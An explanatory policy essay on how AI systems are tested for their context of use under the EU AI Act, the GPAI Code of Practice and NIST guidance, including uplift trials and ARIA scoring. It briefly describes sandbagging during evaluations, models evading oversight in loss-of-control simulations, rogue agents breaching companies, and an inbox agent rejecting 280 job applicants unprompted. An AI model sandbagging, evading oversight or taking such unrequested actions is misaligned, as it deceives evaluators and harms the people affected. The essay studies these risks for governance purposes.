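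In the clearest example, a company builds a recruiting tool on top of the assistant. The tool sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, then returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), even though it made no technical change to the assistant. (This assumes that broad marketing had not already made the assistant high-risk under the Commission's draft.) The company must then test the tool from scratch for the jobs and applicants it has in mind. The tests must cover the prompt too, because a different prompt could produce a different ranking.

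In the next case, which is close to the office assistant described earlier, HR staff still rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it less clear that this makes the company a provider. Under the Commission's draft, software that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the recruitment category, while software that assesses how well a candidate matches the job description falls inside it. Comparing two candidates against the vacancy is therefore high-risk. A summary is harder to classify, because summarising involves leaving things out, and omitting a job can keep someone from getting an interview.

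Yet those passages classify systems by what the provider intends, and an HR employee who types a question into a chat window hasn't obviously changed anyone's intention. DLA Piper starts from the view that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose in the regulatory sense, and so may take on provider duties. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines the purpose as the use "intended by the provider". It would make more sense to ask whether the company decided on the new use, for example by issuing an official prompt for comparing applicants or training HR staff to compare them with the tool. But a company could then avoid the duties by deliberately not finding out how its staff use the tool.

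The same problem arises when university lecturers use the assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then grade students' work by hand. They don't give the assistant any students' answers, but a mistake in a model answer could lead them to mark down every student who got the question right. Schnurr leaves open whether this support is close enough to the high-risk education uses in Annex III to make the university a provider.

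### When the purpose comes from the agent

Schnurr's last variant gives the assistant external tools and the ability to plan, and connects it to the organisation's systems. It may then contribute to a high-risk purpose although nobody deployed it for one. Suppose an employee tells such an agent to clear the HR inbox. The agent finds 300 job applications, picks out 20 that look promising, and rejects the other 280. Although the employee only wanted an empty inbox, the agent has selected job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

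Article 25(1)(c) applies when a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party modifies the intended purpose. The agent cannot be the provider, because only people and organisations can be providers under the Act. The employee gave an ordinary instruction, the company gave the agent access to the inbox, and the seller supplied the ability to read, judge and send. It is hard to show that any of them modified the purpose. Schnurr considers the provision poorly suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation that runs it. If no one modified the purpose and the seller had consistently excluded recruitment, there may be no provider with a duty to test the agent on job applications.

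An agent that is high-risk from the start can also change its behaviour while it is running, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls "behavioral drift". For example, a recruitment agent with a memory might learn over several months that managers rarely interview people with long commutes, and start ranking them lower without any update from the vendor or change of settings by the employer. If the vendor foresaw this kind of learning and set limits on it, the drift may not be a substantial modification. But nobody can show that the agent stayed within those limits without tracing how its behaviour has changed. The paper concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

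They recommend that providers begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The inbox agent's inventory would include reading applications and sending email, which is enough for a tester to see that the agent could reject people. The provider or the company could then test that behaviour or remove the permission to send. An inventory works less well for an agent with an open web browser, because no one could list everything it might reach. And even if an inventory shows that a high-risk use is possible, it doesn't settle who has to test for that use.

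### How much use should make a deployer the provider

One argument for a low threshold is that an applicant suffers the same harm from a bad ranking whether the employer bought a recruitment tool or an employee pasted CVs into a chat window. If only the purpose-built tool needs testing, employers also have a reason to prefer the untested assistant, because it is cheaper. A high threshold would leave many such uses untested as long as nobody officially approved them.

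Schnurr is more worried about a low threshold, which could turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. He also warns that an expansive reading of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. Both concerns are reasonable, though they also suit the companies behind CERRE's series. Suppose 10,000 companies license one assistant, and HR staff in a tenth of them use it to compare applicants. A low threshold would turn 1,000 of them into providers, each required to test largely the same product. Many would be too small to do it properly, since a firm that hires three people a year may not have the roughly 200 pairs of applicants needed for a test like the shop tool's.

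The case for testing these uses is therefore stronger than the case for making every employer test them. The assistant's supplier could run one large test and share the results, but under Article 25(2), a supplier that has clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one doesn't have to cooperate with an employer that becomes the new provider. A small employer would then have to test a product without being able to see how it works.

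*Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, but sets no deadline for either. According to the Commission's draft on classification, the Article 25 guidelines, still in preparation, will explain in more detail when each of the three routes applies. They will not bind companies or national authorities.

Schnurr wants lists of changes that do and do not count, with worked examples and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. He points to EU guidance on medical device software, which combines such examples with a flowchart, and to draft cybersecurity guidance, where the test is whether an update creates risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. Both would help the retailer that retrains its hiring tool. They would help the company with the inbox agent less, because they rely on an earlier assessment and the agent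 never had one.

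## Testing a general-purpose model before its uses are known

The office assistant and the inbox agent described above both run on general-purpose models, whose developers usually test them before release. Those tests are much more likely to cover biological weapons than job applications. A model on its own has no intended purpose to test against, so testers start from a harm they want to prevent and work out how the model could contribute to it.

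### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model, but Article 55 doesn't list any uses to test.

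The Safety and Security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how providers can comply with Article 55. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that sign can rely on it to show compliance, while the others still have to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused.

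Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyber-attacks; people losing control of a model; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also run their own process to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

Discrimination in hiring could qualify as one of these other risks, but the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also undervalue a foreign school certificate, so a provider could reasonably argue for leaving job applicants off its list.

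### A scenario takes the place of a deployment context

The Code requires the provider to write risk scenarios for each risk on the list, describing how the model could lead to the harm. The provider judges how many scenarios it needs and how detailed they should be.

Suppose a scenario involves a biology graduate who works alone, has six months and a modest budget, and uses the model to plan and troubleshoot work on a dangerous pathogen. Each of these details determines part of the test, much as "no experience needed" did for the shop tool. Testers would recruit graduates for a trial, and should probably allow them many attempts because the person in the scenario has six months. The same model might add very little for a state laboratory with fifty scientists, who would already know most of what it could tell them.

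The Code's third appendix requires testers to try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by improving the prompts, giving it more computing time or training it further. At a minimum, they must match what realistic misusers in the scenario could get out of the model. They must also match the expected context of use, including the tools and the scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps).

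"Expected" covers products that the provider plans or is considering. For example, a provider that plans to sell a coding agent can't test the model only in a chat window. "Expected" also covers products that others already build on similar models, if the provider knows about them and can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way.

Choices such as the number of attempts can greatly affect a test's result. Suppose a model succeeds at one step of a cyber-attack in 5% of attempts (an invented figure) and the attempts are independent. A tester who tries once will probably see a failure, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92. Repeated attempts help less with laboratory instructions, because the person following them may not know which of 50 answers is correct, whereas a cyber-attacker can usually tell when an attempt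 has worked.

The provider makes nearly all of these decisions. It writes the scenarios, judges which misusers are realistic and sets the level of risk it will accept. It must then justify the result in a report to the Commission's AI Office and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A provider that assumed nobody would connect the model to laboratory robots, for example, should say so there.

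Outsiders have some say in the testing. The Code requires the provider to use independent external evaluators as well as its own testers, unless it can't find qualified evaluators or the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The AI Office can question the provider's report and, since August 2026, run its own tests on the model, but the provider doesn't need the Office's approval before release.

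Unlike the shop tool's provider, the provider of a general-purpose model can't avoid testing for the four mandatory risks by forbidding weapons work in its terms of service, because someone planning a poisoning is unlikely to obey them. It can still make the test easier by assuming that person has little skill.

### Why testers look for the worst case

The weighted average above multiplied the system's accuracy in each context by that context's share of use. For weapons, the shares hardly matter, because a person who wants to misuse a model looks for the setting in which it helps most. If *a(c)* now stands for the model's chance of giving the dangerous help in setting *c*, testers want to know:

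worst-case capability = max *a(c)*, over all settings *c* that a misuser could arrange

The term *p(c)*, the share of use, no longer appears, so a developer can test a model for this kind of danger without knowing what most customers will do with it. This is the main reason such tests are possible before release.

Testers can try only some of the settings, however, so the best score they find is a lower limit on the true maximum. A single dangerous answer proves that the model can give dangerous help, but finding none doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt or a new tool may later draw one out. The model may also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) added sandbagging to the risks that its voluntary guidance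 covers, and the Code requires testers to minimise it.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US federal government has relied on agreements with developers. NIST's centre for frontier AI, originally the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST has now replaced "AI" with "SI" in many places.

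On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, extending an arrangement that began with other developers. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Evaluators from across government can take part, and the agreements also support testing in classified environments.

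Developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these models is more useful for finding the worst case than for reproducing the deployment context, since hardly any customer will use them in that form. Safeguards can fail, and testers who work only with the protected model may learn how well it refuses requests but not what it can do when its safeguards fail. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so a version without safeguards is a realistic setting for testing it. The centre has evaluated several open-weight models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

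NIST's centre covers a narrow range of risks. Its web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and confirms that agreements with developers are voluntary. The May announcement doesn't specify who writes the scenarios or what happens after a bad result. Since a developer can decline to take part, the centre presumably can't stop a release.

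The centre does some work closer to actual use. NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, to support evaluation when the government buys AI for its USAi programme. A buyer can tell testers who will use the system and for what purpose, which the developer of a new model often can't do.

### Measuring what AI adds to a person's abilities

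A model that can answer hard questions about viruses may still not make anyone more dangerous, because people might have found the same answers in a textbook. Researchers therefore measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with AI and without it. On 24 November 2026 the centre published draft guidance on evaluating uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, which it introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The public can comment until 22 February 2027. The final version will be voluntary, like NIST's other guidance.

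Uplift studies are often randomised controlled trials (RCTs), the design medical researchers use to test drugs. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running these trials. Even a simple hypothetical trial shows why the results can be hard to use.

Suppose 200 biology graduates work on a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. If 6 of the first 100 succeed and 12 of the second 100, the uplift is 6 percentage points, a doubling of the success rate. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +14 points, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 700 people in each group.

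The designers also have to choose the comparison. If the first group may use last year's model, the new model will probably show less uplift than it would against the internet alone, even though it gives the same help. If a developer always compares with the previous release, each new model could add a few points of uplift without ever producing an alarming result. Comparing with the internet alone would show the total uplift, but it may show little about what one more release changes if the older models remain available.

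The choice of participants matters just as much, because complete beginners may fail with or without the model and experts may succeed either way. Both groups could therefore show little uplift even if graduates gain a lot. The harmless task must also be difficult in the same ways as the dangerous one, which the designers can't fully check without doing the dangerous task. A developer that reports "no significant uplift" should therefore state whom it tested, what they could use and the smallest effect the trial could have detected.

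### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to the most advanced AI models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order is voluntary for developers and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework for testing these models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework covers the hacking capabilities of advanced US models and came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

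The White House didn't publish its voluntary AI testing framework, the metrics or the date companies would start using it, according to the journalist Sherri Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it, and there was no sign of a release by early December.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group's own account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the framework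 rests on.

The government quickly produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

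That refusal came on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post about the government's letter, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protections for its internal deliberations and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

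There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knows the exact test tasks can train its model on them, and a published list of weaknesses could help attackers. It's harder to see why the public can't know which kinds of model the framework covers or what sort of attacker it assumes. Without that information, a hospital or a bank can learn very little from a company's announcement that its model has been through the government's tests.

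Another 28 of the withheld records are messages to AI companies that identify "trusted partners" the government has cleared to use a model before its general release. Allen argues that the executive branch is in effect choosing which products companies can release and which customers get them. The messages support the claim about customers, at least for early access, but don't show that the government can stop a release. If the partners are mainly organisations that fix security flaws, choosing them also reduces the danger directly. The government is temporarily limiting who can use the model instead of testing it for every possible user.

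A separate voluntary agreement may bring in more outside testers. In late September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, while the standards for controls are due in January. The companies may therefore have auditors before anyone has settled what the controls should achieve.

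### The case against testing models alone

Many researchers doubt that testing the model is the right approach in the first place. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that regulators should generally target uses and their consequences. (One of the four authors works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft is among the companies that rules on models affect.)

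They argue that a model's uses raise different concerns, whether it is writing children's stories, drafting legal documents or screening job applicants. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, and those properties are poor guides to harm. A threshold for computing power may cover a harmless climate model and miss a bot that spreads misinformation but took little computing power to train.

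Wang and colleagues compare the AI Act's training threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers switched to inducing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, although the resulting crops may be just as risky. AI developers could likewise look for ways to get the same abilities with less computing power. This is a good objection to the threshold but a weaker one to the tests, which measure what a model can do regardless of how its developer trained it.

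The next premise is that tests of general abilities, such as reasoning, may not predict how a model will behave in use, because they often don't resemble the tasks people give it, and a different prompt or further training can change its behaviour a lot. This is convincing for ordinary performance. A supermarket couldn't tell from a high reasoning score whether the model can rank applicants for a stockroom job. For dangerous abilities, testers can try many prompts and tools and report the model's best result, though they may still miss the prompt or tool that brings out the ability.

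Wang and colleagues argue that concrete harms come from the combination of a model and its application, so testing the model alone can't properly reveal them. They cite S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". In their view, such an assessment leaves out the users, design decisions and organisations that shape what happens.

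### Dangers that follow the model

The argument for testing models starts from the fact that people who misuse a model choose what to use it for. Rules for recruitment software can constrain an employer, who wants to stay in business and has to deal with regulators. Such rules don't constrain someone who buys direct access to a model, or downloads one, to plan an attack. In that case, the model's developer may be the last party that both knows about the danger and is willing to reduce it.

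Barrett and colleagues take a similar approach in their guidance, which builds on NIST's framework. They advise developers to identify foreseeable misuse of the model itself, including help with cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also recommend giving each task to whoever has the information and ability to do it. A developer can usually test a model for dangerous abilities far better than its customers can.

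The argument also depends on how severe the harm could be. If a hiring tool treats an applicant unfairly, the applicant can complain and perhaps get compensation, although that's often difficult. Nobody can undo an epidemic, so waiting to see which uses turn out to be harmful is a much worse plan for pathogen risks than for hiring.

The argument's weakest premise is that these dangers are nearly independent of the setting. Wang and colleagues point out that weapons threats still depend on real-world capabilities, and a person with perfect instructions may lack the materials or the manual skill. A test can show that the model has removed one obstacle, but estimating the chance of an attack requires a scenario that covers the others. In cybersecurity, the ability to find flaws also helps the people who repair them, so a rising score might mean more danger or less, depending on who gets the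 model first.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, if rules on uses are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms. Help with biological weapons could plausibly meet all three conditions. The table shows how much a test of the model alone seems likely to reveal about several risks.

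| Risk | What a test of the model alone can show | What depends on the setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with a biological weapon | Whether the model supplies knowledge that people lack | Materials, laboratory skill and intent |
| Cyber-attacks | Whether the model can find and exploit flaws | The target's defences, and whether defenders get the model first |
| Loss of control | Whether the model tries to evade oversight in simulations | The permissions it has and the systems it can reach |
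| False citations in legal documents | Roughly how often the model invents sources | Access to a legal database, and whether a lawyer checks |
| Bad rankings of applicants in one shop | Very little | The jobs, the applicants, the prompt and the manager |
| The same bias in many hiring products | Whether the model marks down certain careers under many prompts | Whether the products rely on that judgement |

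The shared bias in the last row doesn't clearly belong on either side. Barrett and colleagues list "correlated bias and discrimination" among the factors that can make a model's impact severe. Each employer sees only its own applicants, so it may never notice the pattern. The model's developer could look for it before release by giving the model pairs of CVs that differ only in, say, a three-year career break, and repeating the comparison with hundreds of different prompts. This would take little work compared with a biosecurity trial, but neither Article 55 nor the Code clearly requires it.

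## NIST guidance asks each organisation to name its own context

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act that specifies what an employer buying the office assistant, or its supplier, must test. The employer can instead use the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, though a customer can write it into a contract with a supplier. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each part of the framework, and NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" of them as they like.

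NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, Map covers the context, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds. Each function contains numbered outcomes, three of which (MAP 1.1, MEASURE 2.3 and MEASURE 2.5) connect the description of the context to testing.

### From a description to a test

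Under MAP 1.1 in NIST's *Map*, an organisation documents the system's intended purpose, the settings where it expects to deploy the system, the laws and norms that apply there, and the types of users and their expectations. It also records its assumptions about the purpose and how it plans to test the system. For the office assistant, an accurate entry would list HR staff among the users and comparing applicants among the tasks. Someone would have to ask the HR department first, which nobody did in the example.

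MEASURE 2.3 then calls for the organisation to measure and demonstrate performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". NIST's *Measure* explains that tests on fixed data sets can only predict what might happen, because they rest on "an approximation of expected AI use". It suggests that testers work with user experience specialists, try the system in conditions that aren't ideal, and record how the test setting differs from the deployment environment.

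Listing the differences between the test and actual use takes little effort and is useful. Suppose the employer tests the assistant on 100 complete CVs, using the same careful prompt each time, but HR staff paste in half a CV and type "better than the last one?" A manager who reads a list of these differences can see why the test score is probably too high. But NIST doesn't require anyone to remove them, and it gives no threshold for "similar", so the organisation decides when the test is similar enough.

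Under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation shows that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. The Playbook suggests defining in advance the operating conditions and social setting for the validation. It also suggests logging attempts to use the system outside its validated range and warning the people who rely on it. Such a log would have alerted management to the pasted CVs. (It would also have contained applicants' personal data, so the employer would need rules on who may read it.)

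The same part of the Playbook covers whether a test measures the right thing. Developers can't directly observe some qualities, such as NIST's example of "hireability", so they measure a proxy, such as agreement with experienced recruiters. If the assistant agrees with recruiters 85% of the time, it may have learned to pick good employees, or it may have learned the recruiters' prejudices. An organisation that follows MEASURE 2.5 has to explain why its proxy is a good one.

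For MEASURE 1.1, the Playbook suggests that organisations record the metrics they considered but did not use, and justify leaving any identified risk unmeasured. The provider of the shop tool described earlier could measure the tool by its agreement with a panel or by the number of recruits still in the job after six months. If the provider recorded the metric it rejected, a customer could ask whether it had done so because the tool scored badly.

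### Who is meant to do it

None of these outcomes specifies who is responsible. Under NIST's guidance, all "AI actors" share responsibility for deciding whether and how to use AI in a given context. NIST uses the term for everyone with a role in building, deploying or running a system. The Playbook is more specific about whom to involve.

| Outcome | What the organisation does | Whom NIST suggests involving |
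| --- | --- | --- |
| MAP 1.1 | Documents the purpose, users and setting | People from several disciplines, perhaps including outsiders |
| MEASURE 1.3 | Reviews its tests regularly | Internal experts who didn't build the system, or independent assessors |
| MEASURE 2.3 | Tests in similar conditions and records the differences | User-experience specialists, experts on social effects, and affected communities |
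| MEASURE 2.5 | Sets the conditions for validation and records the limits | Experts who know the specific context of use |

The assistant's developer can do all of this for the customers it expects, and the employer can do it for its own HR department. It would be best if both did, because the developer knows the model and the employer knows the jobs. But each could assume that the other had done it. Under the AI Act, an authority can at least try to identify the provider of a high-risk system and demand its test results.

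MEASURE 1.3 comes closest to a check on the organisation's choice of context, since an independent assessor might ask why HR is missing from the description. But the check is weak, because the organisation may use its own staff instead of outsiders and consults users and affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The organisation sets that tolerance itself, so an employer that tolerates a high risk of bad hiring decisions could reasonably decide not to consult any applicants.

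An EU provider can save money on mandatory tests by narrowing its stated purpose, but a US organisation has less reason to do this because it can skip the test altogether. The framework is probably most useful to organisations that already want to find their mistakes and need a method.

NIST is now revising the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST will then revise the Playbook, and will probably remove its advice to maintain a demographically diverse team for MEASURE 2.3. It is less clear what will happen to the advice under MEASURE 2.2 to break results down by race, age, gender, disability and region, a testing method that testers need to find groups whose poor results are hidden by an average.

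### What the Generative AI Profile adds

The framework's first step is much harder for a product with thousands of uses. In July 2024 NIST published a supplement for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. This one, which is also voluntary, covers models and applications that people can use across many sectors.

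The Profile starts from 12 risks rather than one context. These risks include help with weapons, confabulation (confident but false output), harmful bias, and over-reliance by users. NIST acknowledges that some known risks are hard to estimate because users, uses, inputs and outputs vary so widely.

NIST's guidance also sorts risks by scope: a single model or system, a specific use, or the whole "ecosystem". One ecosystem risk is "algorithmic monoculture", where many organisations rely on the same model and can end up with the same hiring bias. NIST's method is not well suited to finding this risk, because each organisation describes and tests only its own setting.

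For MAP 1.1, the Profile adds that an organisation should consider observed patterns of use as well as the intended environment, and should plan for foreseeable misuse and "off-label" use. Considering observed use is good advice for the office assistant, since the employer would learn more from the first month's logs than from any planning meeting. A developer has no such patterns to observe before the first release, although a small trial or an older product could supply some.

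The compliance site myctrl.tools lists the Profile's additions to the MEASURE outcomes. Under MEASURE 2.3, organisations should compare models on benchmarks before choosing one to fine-tune, check claims about capabilities with empirically validated methods, and share pre-deployment test results with the relevant people. Under MEASURE 2.5, the Profile warns against judging a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. Passing a professional licensing exam, for instance, doesn't show that a model can do the job.

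All of this should improve a test once someone has chosen what to test, but a developer with 10,000 customers still has to decide which of their uses to test.

### Building a test with the TEVV-Athlon

In 2026 NIST drafted a framework for making that decision in an orderly way. It announced the first public draft, numbered AI 200-2, on 7 August in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, NIST's collective name for ways of checking an AI system. The framework is voluntary, and NIST intends it for everything from simple statistical models to agents.

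*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists four stages for an organisation to work through: "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". The organisation names its context in the first stage, when it states what it wants to learn. It then decides what to measure and how, runs the tests, and works out what the results mean for its decision.

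The first two stages produce a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment made up of Events, Tools and Blocks. The organisation tests the system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, each of which relates to a concept the organisation wants to measure.

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a recruitment agent wrongly rejects qualified people for warehouse jobs. (The example, its figures and its division into Event, Tools and Blocks are invented.) The Event could be a trial in which managers use the agent on 300 old applications, including 80 from people an expert panel considers qualified. The Tools could be the panel's rating sheet and a log of the agent's actions. One Block could cover the agent's wrong rejections and another the managers' corrections.

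In the trial, the agent rejects 12 of the 80 qualified applicants and the managers reverse three of those rejections, so nine, or about 11%, remain rejected. At the last stage, the employer should notice that with only 80 qualified applicants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 20%. It should also notice that the trial covered no office jobs, and that the managers may have been unusually careful because they knew they were in a trial.

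Suppose the employer had instead started by asking whether the agent fills vacancies faster. It might have found that the agent cuts the time from 30 days to 18, and bought it. The employer would have gone through the same four stages without measuring wrong rejections.

No outside authority has to approve the question, so only people inside the organisation or readers of its results can challenge it. Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, suggests that compliance staff ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what it left untested. Asking what was left untested would reveal the missing rejections, provided the person asking has no stake in the purchase.

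Marks sees the framework's flexibility as part of its value. He has watched organisations become very good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk, and he expects pressure to turn this framework into another checklist. The draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it their target. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) also presents the draft as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

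This is a fair criticism of standard tests. Vendors would soon build hiring tools to pass a fixed benchmark, which might have little to do with warehouse jobs in one town. But Goodhart's law also applies to measures that an organisation picks for itself, and a department that has already decided to buy the agent can pick an easy one. Customers also can't easily compare vendors that each designed their own assessment. Publishing the objective before the tests begin, and letting employees or applicants comment on it, would remove some of the temptation to pick an easy measure without imposing the same test on everyone. NIST says the more general TEVV draft it is preparing for standards bodies will also build on "organization-defined requirements and objectives".

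### When NIST writes the scenarios

NIST took the opposite approach in a voluntary pilot called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in scenarios it had designed. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says that ARIA is not meant for "operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes", so a good score doesn't amount to approval.

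The three scenarios were deliberately harmless. NIST (2025) told its testers which more serious risk each one stood for.

| Scenario | What the application has to do | What it stands in for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
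| Pathfinder | Help plan a trip with correct facts | Stating false information with confidence |

NIST tested the applications at three levels. One was model testing, which used fixed prompts. For example, the Meal Planner prompts asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, first for a vegetarian, then for under $50, then for somebody with coeliac disease.

Red teamers tried to make the applications fail, for instance by getting one to suggest a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers used the applications for tasks they might do in everyday life, such as planning a trip they chose themselves, and stopped when they had what they needed. Both groups then filled in questionnaires.

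An application could break its rules by releasing something it should withhold or by withholding something it should share. A TV application that refused to name the actors' other shows would fail, even if it never revealed an ending. This rule is sensible because otherwise the safest application would be one that refused to answer anything.

In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki says people are included because they can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time". Field testers can reveal problems that a fixed prompt would miss because its author did not think to look for them. In the pilot, they had a "Free Play" session on a topic of their choice before each scenario, although the scenarios covered only television, food and travel.

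Because NIST wrote the scenarios, no developer could leave out a task that its application did badly. But the scenarios may have little to do with the places where people will use the applications. An application that withholds the ending of a TV series might still reveal a patient's diagnosis. Spoilers are widely available online and probably in the model's training data, while a diagnosis is stored in a hospital database, and different safeguards protect the two. Under MEASURE 2.5, NIST suggests that testers show that a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Here, that would mean checking whether applications that guard spoilers well also guard private records well.

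### How ARIA's scores add up

The testing produced 508 dialogues. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on them, of which 964 concerned risk. In the main set of risk annotations, the annotators found 185 violations of the rules and 445 cases with no violation, and couldn't decide in 111. In a separate "calibrated" set, they found 49 violations and 218 cases without one.

NIST combined the results in a measurement tree, a method that *Branching Out* (2025) describes in general form. The tree starts with individual questions, such as whether an annotator saw a risk or a tester found the answer complete. It combines these into scores for annotators and for users, then one score for each level of testing, and finally a score for the application's validity and reliability. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means riskier. The appendix gives three examples.

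| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparing the applications is not meaningful, because each one performed a different task. Only figures within the same row can therefore be compared, and application C's 6.30 doesn't mean it is worse than application A.

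In all three rows, the overall score equals the highest of the three levels. This is cautious, since a plain average would give application C about 4.2 and partly hide its poor result with fixed prompts. But the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high, because taking the maximum favours scores that chance errors have raised. The example scores come without margins of error, though NIST plans to improve how it treats uncertainty.

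Lower in the tree, the published figures fit a mix of means and medians. Each red-teaming or field-testing score is the mean of an annotator score and a user score. The annotator score matches the mean of its items, but the user score in field testing matches the median, the middle value when the answers are put in order.

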